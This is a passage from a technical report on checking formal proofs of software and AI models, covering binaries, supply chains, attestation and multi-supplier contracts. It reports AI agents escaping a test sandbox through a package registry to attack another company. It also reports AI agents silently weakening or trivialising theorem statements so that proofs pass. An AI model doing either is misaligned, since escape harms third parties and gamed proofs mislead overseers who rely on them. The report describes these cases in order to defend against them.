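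The other conditions fail more often than the consistency of the theory. None of the 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found concerns consistency. Eleven are in the shim layer and concern the schema, two are in specifications and concern the definitions, and three are in tools and concern the checker.

Kang and Kim illustrate the schema with an incident from July 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated sandbox, and about 700 of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face. They got out through the package registry, a server that supplied them with software. The testers had modeled the registry only as a way to fetch packages, but the agents could also make it send requests to other servers. A proof that the sandbox was safe under the testers' model would have been valid, but the agents would still have escaped.

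AI-written models need particular care. Tolmach and Klaus cite a team that asked Claude to model how the database Etcd keeps its servers in agreement. Claude's model was essentially the one in the original research paper, and it passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. In the same team's tests, leading AI systems scored nearly 100% on syntax but about 46% on whether their models matched the real software.

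### What to do on receiving a proof

Lean's manual treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious and recommends checking them with a tool called comparator. The recipient first writes a "challenge" file, which states the theorem without a proof. Comparator builds the supplier's proof in a sandbox and confirms that its theorem and all the definitions behind it match the challenge. It also checks the axioms and passes the proof to several kernels. If the recipient's file defines `limit` as 50, a supplier's file that defines it as 500 fails. The recipient can still make a mistake in the challenge.

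An outside party, such as a hospital's testing laboratory, could combine this with the tests above:

1. Write the theorem and its definitions, or take them from a standards body. If the supplier wrote them, have someone independent read every definition.
2. Try the specification on concrete cases. Find a realistic input that satisfies all the premises, and confirm that a deliberately broken program violates the specification.
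3. Build the proof in a sandbox, using the exact version of the proof assistant that the supplier names, provided that it has no known soundness bugs.
4. Confirm that the theorem matches and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. In solver-based tools, search for instructions that assume a fact or exclude code from checking.
5. Run several up-to-date kernels. Count a crash, a timeout or a disagreement as a rejection.
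6. Give the same set-up a false theorem and confirm that it rejects it.
7. List what the proof assumes about the network, the hardware and other software, and test each assumption on the real system. Confirm also that the proof is about the delivered file.

Once the laboratory has set this up, software can do steps 3 to 6 for every new release. The other steps need people who understand both infusion pumps and formal logic, but much of their work carries over to the next release if the specification and surroundings stay the same.

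## Tying the proof to the software that is delivered and run

Suppose a laboratory accepts a proof that the infusion pump's limiter never outputs more than 50. The proof is about a few lines of source code, but the pump runs machine instructions. A compiler produced those instructions, a build server packaged them, the supplier delivered the package, and the pump's loader copied it into memory. An error or an attacker could change the limiter at any of these steps without invalidating the proof about the source code.

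### From source code to machine code

A supplier can avoid trusting the compiler by using one that comes with its own proof, such as CompCert. *A Deep Dive into seL4's Binary Verification Story* (Spinale, 2025) gives two reasons why the developers of the seL4 kernel did not use CompCert. CompCert's output runs more slowly than that of GCC, the standard compiler, and its proof would not connect to seL4's because it uses a different logic and a different formal description of C.

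The seL4 team lets GCC compile the kernel and then checks the result, a method called translation validation. Sewell, Myreen and Klein, in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, applied it to 9,500 lines of C. It has three steps:

1. One program translates each C function into a simple graph language. Anything C forbids, such as an integer overflow, leads to an error node.
2. Another program translates the machine code into the same language, using a formal description of the processor.
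3. For each pair of functions, an SMT solver searches for a case in which both start with the same inputs and memory, the C version reaches no error, and the results differ. If no such case exists, GCC translated that function correctly.

Loops need an extra step. In the array-summing routine, the source reads `a[i]` and adds 1 to `i`. A compiler may drop `i` and keep only an address `p`, which grows by 4 on each pass. The tool then has to find a relation that holds whenever both versions reach the top of the loop:

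```
p = a + 4i, and s has the same value in both
```

The relation holds at the start, when `i` is 0 and `p` equals `a`. On each pass, both versions read the same number, then `i` grows by 1 and `p` by 4, so the relation still holds. The part of the tool that guesses the relation can be wrong without doing harm, because the solver checks the guess.

The original work left out assembly routines and some hardware accesses. The team later covered RISC-V, the first 64-bit processor design with such a proof, according to microkerneldude's *seL4 on RISC-V verified to binary code* (2021). In September 2025 Spinale reported that the tool had to catch up with changes to both seL4 and GCC, and that a rewrite was unfinished.

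The proofs apply only to particular configurations of seL4, and only some of them extend to machine code. seL4's *Verified Configurations* notes that none covers the kernel's start-up or address translation for devices. The seL4 project reports no functional defects in verified code since 2009, but it does report small defects in every kind of unverified code, including start-up code, and in assumptions about the compiler and the hardware.

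Another option is to prove properties of the machine code directly, as Anthropic and Theorem did, so that the proof doesn't rely on the compiler being correct. *Trustworthy Verification of RISC-V Binaries Using Symbolic Execution in HolBA* (2025) does this for a cipher and for part of a small kernel. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) use AI agents to verify a small operating system against a much more detailed model of a RISC-V computer, which includes interrupts, address translation and power failures.

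With a proof about machine code, the recipient does not need to know who built the file or how, because they can compute the theorem from the delivered file, as Necula and Lee's kernel did.

Any such proof still assumes that the processor follows its formal description. Hickey tried to extend the chain of proofs into the chip. Lean's kernel checked the step from the specification to the generated hardware designs. Separate equivalence checkers covered the steps below that, and Lean did not check their results. The version submitted on August 10 had 902 flip-flops (one-bit memory cells), of which 288 came from designs that the kernel had checked. AI agents wrote the rest of the hardware code.

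### From the build server to the customer

If the proof is about source code, the recipient needs evidence that the delivered file came from that source. The most direct evidence is a reproducible build, where someone else compiles the same source and gets the same file, byte for byte. This requires the source, all the build tools, an identical set-up and about as much computing power as the original build. Ron and Monperrus (2026), in *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation*, note that these conditions are often not met. An undisclosed patch or a slightly different environment is enough to change the file.

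A recipient who cannot rebuild the file can rely on a provenance record, a signed statement of how, from what and by whom the software was built. SLSA, a set of industry guidelines for supply-chain security, defines what such a record contains. Enyedi (2026), in *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age*, explains how it fits with two other systems: in-toto provides the format for the signed statement, and Sigstore lets developers sign with short-lived keys linked to an online identity, then enters the signatures in a public log. A much simplified record for the pump might look like this:

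```
source     digest 51c0…
compiler   digest 9e2f…
output     digest a7d4…
signed by  the supplier's build server
```

A digest is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. The hospital checks that the first digest matches the source in the proof and that the third matches the file it received. It has to trust that the build server produced that file from that source.

Provenance records show where software came from, not whether it is correct. An older draft of SLSA puts code quality "out of scope" and states that SLSA alone cannot establish that software is safe. In the attack on XZ Utils, a compression package, the attacker spent a long time earning the trust of the project's volunteers and then hid malicious code in its test files. An accurate provenance record would still have named the genuine project as the source. In the SolarWinds attack, the attackers inserted their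 code before the company signed its updates, so the updates that about 18,000 organisations downloaded carried the company's real signature.

Ron and Monperrus want to remove the need to trust the build server. They run the compiler inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which records every step of a computation and produces a short cryptographic proof that the steps were done correctly. The supplier and recipient first agree on a compiler, and the recipient then gets a receipt that links that compiler, the digest of the source and the compiled output. In tests, the researchers changed the compiler, the source or the output, or reused an old receipt, and the recipient's check rejected the receipt every time.

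Compiling with a proof is far slower than ordinary compiling. For 200 randomly generated programs, it took a median of 79 seconds, compared with 0.009 seconds without a proof. The slowest took 16 minutes. Results were similar for 52 files from two cryptographic libraries. Checking a receipt took about 50 seconds. In that time, a recipient with the source and the compiler could recompile a typical test program more than 5,000 times. Checking time barely grew with program size, so the method may eventually make sense for software that takes hours to build.

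The prototype uses a small teaching compiler and stops at assembly language, so the proof does not cover the final steps to a working program. The proof also shows only that this compiler ran, so a faulty compiler would produce a faulty program with a valid receipt. Ron and Monperrus suggest running a certifying compiler inside the virtual machine, which would produce a proof of safety and a proof of origin together.

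### From delivery to execution

The hospital may hold the right file while the pump runs a different one. Remote attestation addresses this with a signed report from a chip stating which software it has loaded. A typical version works as follows:

1. When the pump starts, a small program built into the chip computes the digest of the next program before running it, and stores the digest where later software cannot change it. Each program does the same for the one after it.
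2. The hospital sends the pump a random number.
3. The chip signs the digests and the random number with a secret key that should never leave the chip.
4. The hospital checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. It confirms that the report contains its own random number, which rules out an old report, and compares the digests with those of the software it approved.

Commercial processors with features such as Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV can already attest to software running in a protected area that the rest of the computer cannot read or alter. But the hospital has to trust the manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such areas, in some cases including the signing keys, which would let someone sign a false report. The danger is greatest when the suspected cheat owns the machine, because the owner has physical access to the hardware.

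Even an accurate report covers only what the chip loaded. If the software has a memory error, an attacker may take it over later without changing the recorded digest. A proof of memory safety rules out many such takeovers.

Attestation reports what is running but does not stop anything. A chip or loader that refused unproved software, as Russell proposes, would need several more parts:

- a safety policy that ordinary software cannot change
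- a formal description of the processor, so that it can turn the delivered file into a theorem
- a proof checker, with enough memory to run it
- a lock that prevents changes to the program after the check
- a way to correct mistakes in the policy and the checker

The memory requirement could exclude small devices. Necula and Lee's proofs needed very little memory to check, but Claude's proofs about open-source libraries are far longer. A laboratory could check the proof once and sign the program, and the pump would then check only the signature. This is practical, but the pump would again rely on whoever holds the signing key.

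The lock causes trouble for programs that generate new instructions as they run, as web browsers do. Scripts are even harder to handle, because the loader treats a Python script as data for the Python interpreter. A proof about the interpreter therefore has to hold for every script anyone might run. The weights of a neural network are also data in this sense.

Lean's developers could fix the bug in their kernel by publishing a new version. A chip with the same bug would also need an update, and whoever could issue that update could also make the chip accept anything. Even Russell's scheme would therefore probably need an authority to maintain the checker.

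Phones and games consoles already block software that lacks an approved signature. The closest widely used equivalent for proofs is Linux's eBPF verifier, which analyzes each program itself instead of checking a proof supplied with it. Chips that require a proof for every program have only been proposed.

### When the machine rounds

A neural network's proof can fail even if the pump runs exactly the right file. Most network verifiers treat weights and outputs as real numbers, whereas processors keep a limited number of digits and round after each operation. The order of operations then affects the answer. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give this example in ordinary double precision:

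```
2^53 + 1 − 2^53 = 0        the 1 is lost in rounding
2^53 − 2^53 + 1 = 1
```

Szász and colleagues built networks that behave differently depending on the numerical precision or the order of additions, and tried eight verifiers on them. Every verifier missed the bad behaviour in some of these networks. They conclude that a verifier needs exact details of how the deployed machine does its arithmetic.

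Networks that nobody has tampered with seem much less fragile. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier that itself has a formal proof of correctness. It certifies an image if the gap between the network's highest score and every other score is larger than any change within a distance `ε` could close:

```
gap > L · ε
```

Here `L` limits how fast the gap can shrink as the image changes. For three normally trained networks, Murray found no certified test image that failed at the standard settings. Murray then altered one of the networks by adding a million to some internal values and later subtracting the effect. The two steps cancel in exact arithmetic, but single-precision numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so 0.30 and 0.34 would both come back as 0.3125. The altered network was still 98.33% accurate, and the certifier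 approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, Murray found a nearby image that the network classified differently.

Murray's remedy is to require a larger gap:

```
gap > L · ε + the largest possible rounding error
```

This makes little difference for simple images. For handwritten digits, the share of test images that the network classified correctly and the method certified fell from 95.4% to 95.2%. For small colour photographs, it fell from 36% to 17%, though extra measurements before deployment raised it to 27.5%. The pump's maker could do something similar by proving that the ideal network never recommends more than 49 and that rounding adds less than 1. Murray's method does not yet cover the specialised arithmetic of AI chips.

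The same language model can write different text on different types of chip. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran three small models on three types of Nvidia chip, using the same software and prompts and always having the model choose the highest-scoring token. Depending on the model and benchmark, the text differed between at least two of the chips for 31% to 100% of problems. The software chooses a different multiplication routine for each chip, which changes the order of additions, and the chips' matrix units round in ways Nvidia has not documented. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny numerical difference can change which one the model chooses, and that choice affects the text that follows.

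Cooper and colleagues wrote routines that add numbers in the same order on every chip, which made the main layers' outputs identical to the last bit. Across twelve combinations of model and benchmark, only one problem still came out differently, because of a part of the model that the routines did not cover.

The differences are mostly predictable. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that the same chip model, software and settings gave identical bits, except in some routines for compressed models, where parallel additions finish in a random order. Changing the number of requests the chip processed together also often changed the result. An auditor who knows all these details can rerun a computation, even on different hardware, and demand an exact match. Cankaya reproduced the results of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor. An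 AI model's attestation report should therefore record the chip model, the library versions and the number of requests in each batch, as well as the digest of the weights.

### After an update

Software changes often, and different changes invalidate different proofs:

| Change | What survives | What the supplier must redo |
|---|---|---|
| New compiler version | Proof about the source | The link from source to machine code |
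| Retrained network | Proof of the limiter | Proofs about the network's outputs |
| New type of processor | Proof about the source, if assumptions such as number sizes still hold | Proofs about machine code; rounding analysis |
| Edited source code | Occasionally the whole proof | Usually at least a small repair |

Changing a program's code can break its proof even if the program behaves exactly as before. Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring*, made 458 altered versions of small Lean programs and proved each one equivalent to its original. When they moved some of the code into a helper function, only 4% of the human-written proofs still passed, compared with 13% to 27% of proofs by specialised AI models. A typical proof begins by expanding the definition of the function, which after this change produces only a call to the helper.

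Such failures are often easy to fix. Mandiga and Li tried changing one name in the proof for 139 failures, and this repaired 109 of them. However, their programs were short, and the programs' behaviour had not changed. When a program's behaviour does change, the supplier may need a new argument.

The best figures for a large system come from seL4. According to a talk by the project, specialists take a few days to a few weeks to move its proofs to a new hardware platform. That is far less than the original 20 person-years, but each platform adds combinations that the team must test and maintain.

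AI agents can do some of this work. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex helped repair the proofs of a garbage collector, a program that reclaims unused memory, after the collector was extended to cover data that programs can modify. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026), repairs were slow, and one fix often caused the next error. Worse, the AI silently weakened some statements to make them easier to prove. Comparing each update with the recipient's own copy of the theorem, as comparator does for Lean proofs, would catch such changes.

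Researchers are trying to reuse parts of the earlier search for retrained networks. *MUC-G4* (2025) does this when a supplier compresses a network by storing its weights less precisely or removing neurons. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) saves combinations of ReLU states that the verifier has already ruled out, which made answering later questions up to 1.9 times faster. This method works only while the weights stay the same, so it does not help after retraining.

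A loader that requires proofs can dangerously delay repairs. If someone discovers a serious flaw that the policy does not cover, the supplier may correct the program within hours but need days to produce a new proof, and until then the pump will accept only the flawed version. An emergency exception would solve this, but an attacker could try to use it too. Proofs also never expire, so someone could reinstall an old version that has a valid proof and a known flaw. To prevent this, the loader must also record the oldest version it may accept.

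## Combining proofs from several suppliers

A car may contain a distance sensor from one company, a braking controller from another and hundreds of software libraries from elsewhere. Each supplier can prove things only about its own part. The car can still crash if one part relies on something that another doesn't provide.

### Matching guarantees to assumptions

A component contract states what a component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees when those assumptions hold. *Contract Theories* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2015) proposes that carmakers and suppliers add such technical contracts to their legal ones. When one component's output is another's input, the first component's guarantee must imply the second's assumption. Neither supplier's own proof covers this implication, so whoever combines the parts has to prove it.

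Suppose a car approaches an obstacle at 20 metres a second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. By the formula `v²/(2B)`, it needs 25 metres to stop. The suppliers have proved these contracts:

```
Sensor (A)      guarantees:  distance error at most 0.5 m

Controller (B)  assumes:     distance error at most 0.3 m
                             brakes deliver 8 m/s²
                guarantees:  the car stops in time
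```

B's controller brakes when the measured distance falls to 25.3 metres. If the error is at most 0.3 metres, the true distance is then at least 25 metres, which is just enough. (The example assumes that the sensor measures continuously and the brakes respond without delay.) Both proofs pass their checkers. But with A's sensor, the true distance may be only 24.8 metres when the reading is 25.3, and the car reaches the obstacle at

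```
√(20² − 2 · 8 · 24.8) = √3.2 ≈ 1.8 metres a second
```

Neither supplier has made a mistake. The carmaker would have found the problem by trying to prove that an error of at most 0.5 is always at most 0.3, because an SMT solver refutes that claim immediately. A could then prove a tighter limit, or B could brake at 25.5 metres and prove its guarantee again for the larger error.

The suppliers also have to mean the same thing by "distance". Their formulas could match even if A measures from a sensor behind the windscreen and B measures from the bumper, 1.5 metres further forward. Even an exact reading of 25.3 metres from A's sensor would then leave the bumper only 23.8 metres from the obstacle.

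Now suppose that A proves an error of at most 0.3 metres in light rain. The combined contract assumes light rain and working brakes, and guarantees that the car stops in time. The sensor error no longer appears in it, because, as *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) explains, variables that only connect the components don't belong in the contract that the user receives. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (2026) gives the general rule for components with assumptions A1 and A2 and guarantees G1 and G2:

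```
combined guarantee:   G1 and G2
combined assumption:  (A1 and A2), or not (G1 and G2)
```

By convention, a component counts as keeping its guarantee whenever its assumption fails. Because of the "or not" part, the combined contract doesn't require the car's surroundings to provide what the components already provide for each other. In light rain, for example, an error above 0.3 metres would mean A had broken its guarantee, so the surroundings don't have to prevent it.

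The carmaker can also work backwards from B's controller and the goal for the whole car to compute the least demanding contract that a missing sensor must meet. It could include this contract, called the quotient, in its call for bids before any sensor exists. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* applies the same idea to tasks that people delegate to AI agents.

If a supplier later replaces a component with one that assumes no more and guarantees no less, the other proofs remain valid. Other changes require new checks. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) notes that proofs about individual modules can be reused, but checks of their compatibility depend on the combination. For example, if a payment provider changes its access policy, engineers can find the contracts whose proofs depend on the old policy.

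### When two components rely on each other

Two components can each assume what the other guarantees. *Requirements Analysis of a Quad-Redundant Flight Control System* (2015) gives the example of two components that take each other's outputs as inputs. Each assumes positive inputs and guarantees positive outputs. The argument that all the values therefore stay positive is circular, but such arguments are sometimes valid.

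Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, show the difference with two tiny programs:

```
C:  c starts at 0, then C repeatedly sets c := d
D:  d starts at 0, then D repeatedly sets d := c
```

C guarantees that `c` is always 0 if `d` is always 0, and D guarantees that `d` is always 0 if `c` is always 0. Together, these contracts keep both variables at 0. C also guarantees that `c` eventually becomes 1 if `d` does, and D guarantees that `d` eventually becomes 1 if `c` does. These contracts are also true, but neither variable ever becomes 1.

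"Always 0" can fail only at a particular moment. The contracts rule out a first failure, because the program that failed first would have broken its guarantee while the other program's guarantee still held. "Eventually 1" can fail without any such moment, because both programs can wait forever. Circular reasoning is therefore safest for properties that can fail only at a definite moment. It also needs Abadi and Lamport's condition that the guarantee must hold at least one step longer than the assumption.

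Real products can fail like the second pair of contracts. Suppose a car's controller starts only after the sensor's first reading, and the sensor sends that reading only after the controller starts. Each supplier can prove that its part will start if the other does, but neither part starts, so the car doesn't either.

### Accord and the order of calls

Contracts can also fail to fit together inside a single library. *Function Contracts and Beyond* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a C library for lists of numbers. Its length function assumes that the length fits in a C integer. The first contract for its add function guaranteed only that the result was a valid list. Both functions had proofs, but nobody could prove that a program could safely add two numbers and then ask for the length, because a valid list can be any length. The contract had to guarantee that the result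 is the old list with the new number in front.

The Accord system uses AI agents to write contracts for C functions and prove in Rocq that the functions meet them. If a library has no main program to show how people use it, the agents also write an interface protocol, which describes which calls are allowed at each point, what each call needs, and what memory and values it leaves for the next. The agents then prove that every function's contract supports the protocol. A program that follows the protocol and makes one call at a time therefore never causes a run-time error inside the library.

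A protocol that allowed no calls would pass this test, so Accord must also construct a possible sequence of calls that uses every function. A person approves the contracts in ordinary language before the agents translate them into logic, then reviews the final versions. The customer still has to show that its own program follows the protocol.

Li and colleagues tested Accord on seven cases with 259 functions and proved memory safety for all of them. Five cases included an interface protocol, and two included proofs that functions compute the right results. Human review took between 0.17 and 8 hours per case, and about 26 hours in total. The reviewers were engineers and doctoral students whose verification experience varied, so an outside laboratory might need more or less time.

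The work required much more computing. The 6,626 lines of C needed 500,617 lines of Rocq, about 76 for each line of C. It took up to 2,695 hours of running time and about 210 billion tokens, not counting a case whose token records were lost. On the code for SHA-256, a standard method for computing digests, a general coding agent using the same AI model proved 11 of 25 functions. It proved 19 when a built-in feature kept it working towards the goal. Accord proved all 25 but used about eight times as many tokens as the better of those attempts.

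Accord also helped expose a bug in code outside the seven cases, an older implementation of the digital-signature method SLH-DSA. The agents had written a contract that required callers to choose an algorithm before supplying random bytes. The function's own proof didn't need this condition, and it led a reviewer to examine the opposite order:

1. Before anyone chooses an algorithm, the required number of random bytes is 0, so the library accepts an empty buffer.
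2. Choosing the algorithm raises the required number to 16 but leaves the empty buffer in place.
3. A later function copies 16 bytes from that buffer and reads memory beyond its end.

The library's developers have since fixed the bug. If the reviewer had accepted the condition, the proof would have been valid, but the bug would have remained. Reviewers therefore have to check whether each assumption is a reasonable requirement for the caller or hides a defect.

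### Different provers and models

All of Accord's proofs use the same proof assistant and the same formal description of C, but separate suppliers may choose different ones. If supplier A uses Lean and supplier B uses Rocq, neither kernel can check the other's proofs.

A carmaker could run both checkers and translate only the contracts. Translation is easy for a short contract such as "error at most 0.3 m" but risky for long specifications. In *CompCert4Lean* (2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues had AI agents port the verified compiler CompCert from Rocq to Lean. In their first audit, they found that the agents had reduced 1,091 theorem statements to `True`, which is trivial to prove. If B's assumption about the sensor were reduced to `True`, A's sensor would appear to satisfy it however large its error.

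The audits caught these errors before most of the proof work began. One expert and the agents finished the port in about six weeks and proved all 4,908 obligations. The evidence that the Lean version matches the original still consists of reviews and tests. For example, the two versions produced identical intermediate code for 18,807 programs at all nine stages compared.

Automatic translation can give a stronger guarantee. *Aligning HOL-Light and Rocq libraries formally* (Blanqui and Gontard, 2026) translates proofs from HOL Light to Rocq through Dedukti, a common language for proofs. A direct translation gives Rocq users a theorem about HOL Light's version of the numbers instead of their own, so the researchers also had to prove that Rocq's numbers have the properties that define HOL Light's. They transferred a library of more than 20,000 theorems this way. The translated proofs fill 91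 gigabytes and take Rocq 21 hours to check, while HOL Light takes two and a half hours to check and record the originals.

The translation also adds three axioms to Rocq. Older versions of Rocq's logic contradicted these axioms, and its developers changed the logic partly to allow them. Before combining proofs from two systems, someone therefore has to check that their axioms don't contradict each other.

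Ten proof assistants would need 90 one-way translators to translate directly between every pair, but only 20 if each system translated to and from Dedukti. *Encoding Lean's Type Theory in Dedukti* (Blanqui and Vaishnav, 2026) reports that most of the earlier direct translators are no longer maintained, and presents the first translation of a large part of Lean's logic into Dedukti.

Suppliers might instead settle on one proof assistant because AI works better with it. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 24 hours each to improve the Lean and Rocq versions of the compiler without losing the correctness proof. The Lean version's output ran 11.7% faster than the original compiler's, and the Rocq version's ran 2.3% faster. They ran only one trial with each, so the difference may not be due to Lean.

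Two proofs written in the same proof assistant may still describe different machines. Accord's formal description of C ignores certain rules about data types, so its proofs hold only if the compiler doesn't use those rules to optimise the code. A carmaker that compiled the whole product with this optimisation turned on could invalidate the library's proof without changing the library's code. Accord's proofs are also about C source code, whereas Anthropic and Theorem's are about RISC-V machine code. Combining them would require another proof that connects the two descriptions.

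### Parts that come without a contract

Many open-source parts come with no promise about how they will behave. According to a study that Enyedi cites, nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages depend directly or indirectly on XZ Utils, the compression package with the hidden malicious code. A customer can write and prove a contract for such a library, but the volunteers who maintain it have no duty to keep to the contract in the next release. Enyedi proposes a repository of modules that human reviewers have certified, each with an explicit interface contract. This could work for popular modules if somebody paid the reviewers.

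Existing safety standards create a similar problem. *Certify the Uncertified* (2022) considers equipping cars with Jailhouse, an open-source program that keeps several systems apart on one computer. The paper finds no public documents about how the developers planned or designed Jailhouse, so someone would have to write them from scratch.

The same gap exists when a carmaker builds a voice assistant on another company's language model. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) asks whether companies in this position will have duties under the AI Act even though they can't see inside the model. It also finds the methods in ISO/PAS 8800, the car industry's document on AI safety, incomplete for language models.

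If the model's maker guarantees nothing, the components that receive the model's output must be safe without assuming anything about it. A feature that needs the model's answer to be true can't meet this condition, but a verified braking guard can because it works for any command, provided that it also brakes when a command arrives late or not at all.

### Parts built before their use is known

Car suppliers often develop a part before they know which car will use it. The standard ISO 26262 calls this a "safety element out of context", and its guidelines, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), include examples for whole systems, hardware and software. Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues, in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, describe the procedure:

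1. The supplier writes down the safety requirements and surrounding design it expects.
2. It develops and verifies the part on those assumptions.
3. The carmaker checks the assumptions against the actual car when it integrates the part.

The supplier also delivers a safety manual. According to the *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, a German industry association, the manual describes the constraints on using the part and the work the customer must do. If an assumption doesn't fit the car, the carmaker has to analyse the consequences. *A Semi-Formal Verification Methodology for Efficient Configuration Coverage* (2024) adds that the supplier should verify every configuration of the part or justify leaving some out.

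An engineer following this procedure would catch the faulty combination of sensor and controller by comparing the two manuals. A program could make the comparison if the contracts were formal. Šljivo and colleagues tried contracts on a component that moves the lifting arms of two construction machines to a set position. They distinguish strong contracts, which hold wherever the part is used as intended, from weak ones, which hold only in some settings. For example, supplier A could give a strong contract that the error is at most 0.5 metres in any car, and a weak one that it is at most 0.3 metres in cars with the sensor at a certain height. A carmaker that mounted the sensor at that height could use B's controller unchanged.

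Šljivo and colleagues don't think it is reasonable to express all safety information in logic, so their contracts also contain prose, which a person still has to check.

### What a bill of materials leaves out

To check contracts across a whole product, the carmaker first needs to know what the product contains. A software bill of materials lists the product's software components, usually with each one's supplier, version and dependencies. An AI bill of materials also covers the models and information about their training data. When someone finds a flaw in a library, companies can use these lists to find the products that contain it.

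But knowing a component's name and version isn't enough to tell whether it fits the others. For that, the list would also need the contracts, as in the last two columns here:

| Component | Version | Guarantees | Assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance sensor (A) | 4.1 | Error at most 0.5 m | Light rain |
| Braking controller (B) | 2.7 | Car stops in time | Error at most 0.3 m; brakes deliver 8 m/s² |
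| Compression library | 5.6 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Voice model | 3.0 | Not stated | Not stated |

A program could find the mismatch between the sensor and the controller before anyone built the car. It could also flag the components without contracts, so that engineers could add a guard, run more tests or choose another part.

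## Checking proofs about secret code and models

A supplier with a proved contract may still refuse to let customers check the proof. An ordinary proof describes the code in detail, and the recipient also needs the code itself to work out what the proof must establish. A proof about a neural network refers to the network's weights, which are expensive to produce and often cannot or will not be revealed by their owners, as Wang (2025) notes in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*. Suppliers may be especially reluctant to share these secrets with a foreign buyer or regulator.

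A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that a statement is true which reveals nothing else. The supplier first commits to its secret by publishing a fingerprint that fixes the secret without revealing it. It can then prove statements about the secret, such as these:

- This output came from the committed model.
- The committed model scored 90% on this test.
- The committed program meets this specification for every permitted input.

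Only the statement about the specification is a proof of conformance, though people often confuse these statements. A supplier could prove that an output came from its committed model even if the output recommends a lethal dose.

### From a secret to a short proof

Suppose a network has one neuron with two secret weights, `w1 = 1` and `w2 = 2`. A buyer sends the inputs 3 and 2 and receives `y = 7`, which the supplier computes as `relu(3·1 + 2·2)`. The supplier can prove in four steps that this answer is right.

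The supplier commits to its weights by publishing a digest of them combined with a random number. The random number stops the buyer from testing guesses at the weights by comparing digests. The supplier cannot switch to other weights later because finding some with the same digest is infeasible.

**Turn the statement into arithmetic.** The supplier writes each step of the calculation as an expression that equals 0 if the step is correct:

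```
e1 = p1 − 3·w1
e2 = p2 − 2·w2
e3 = s − p1 − p2
e4 = y·(y − s)        with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ s
```

The last line describes relu by requiring `y` to be either 0 or `s`, and no smaller than either. If the supplier had returned 9 instead of 7, `e4` would be 9 · 2 = 18.

**Produce a short proof.** The supplier commits to the intermediate values `p1`, `p2` and `s` too. All the expressions then go into one polynomial:

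```
E(X) = e1 + e2·X + e3·X² + e4·X³
```

If every step is correct, `E(X)` is 0 for every `X`. If any step is wrong, `E(X)` is 0 for at most three values of `X`, so testing one random value almost certainly exposes the error. With a trillion steps and 2^124 possible values of `X`, a false claim would pass less than once in 10^25 attempts. The supplier computes `X` from a digest of its commitments, so it cannot choose a convenient value. It then reveals only a few combinations of the committed values, which it has masked with random numbers.

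**Check.** The buyer recomputes `X` and confirms that the revealed combinations match the commitments and give 0. The buyer learns that the committed weights produce 7, but not what the weights are, since −1 and 5 would also produce 7.

Real systems arrange these steps more efficiently. They also calculate with remainders after division by a large prime, so a wrong value could pass if it differed from the right one by a multiple of that prime. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a prime of about two billion and proves limits on every intermediate value to rule this out.

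### Proofs that an output came from a model

The buyer needs little computation to check a proof, but the supplier needs a lot to produce one. *DiFR* (2025) reports that the 2024 system zkLLM needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. A model makes one pass for each token it writes, so by one estimate a 2,000-token reply would take 18 days to prove.

Later systems are far faster. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which Anthropic tested on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. The only earlier proof of this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one Nvidia H100 chip:

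| System | Model | Hides the weights | Length proved | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Yes | One inference | 388 s | 0.18 MB | 2.4 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | Yes | 1,024 tokens | About 9 s | 19 MB | 21 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | No | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 141 MB | 19 s |

The systems ran on different hardware, and FlashProve's proving time is an average over batches of 24 requests. Llama 4 Maverick also uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that proving still took 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. Committing to the weights takes another 39 minutes, but one commitment covers about 16 million requests.

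A FlashProve proof also covers only part of how a reply is generated. Solberg notes that by default it checks only one token, the one that the model rates most likely to come next. It does not check random choices between tokens or detect when the provider has cut a reply short. Solberg's own system, Sable, covers every generated token, the random choices and the stopping point. However, Sable is not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of its proofs would reveal a secret model's weights. It therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

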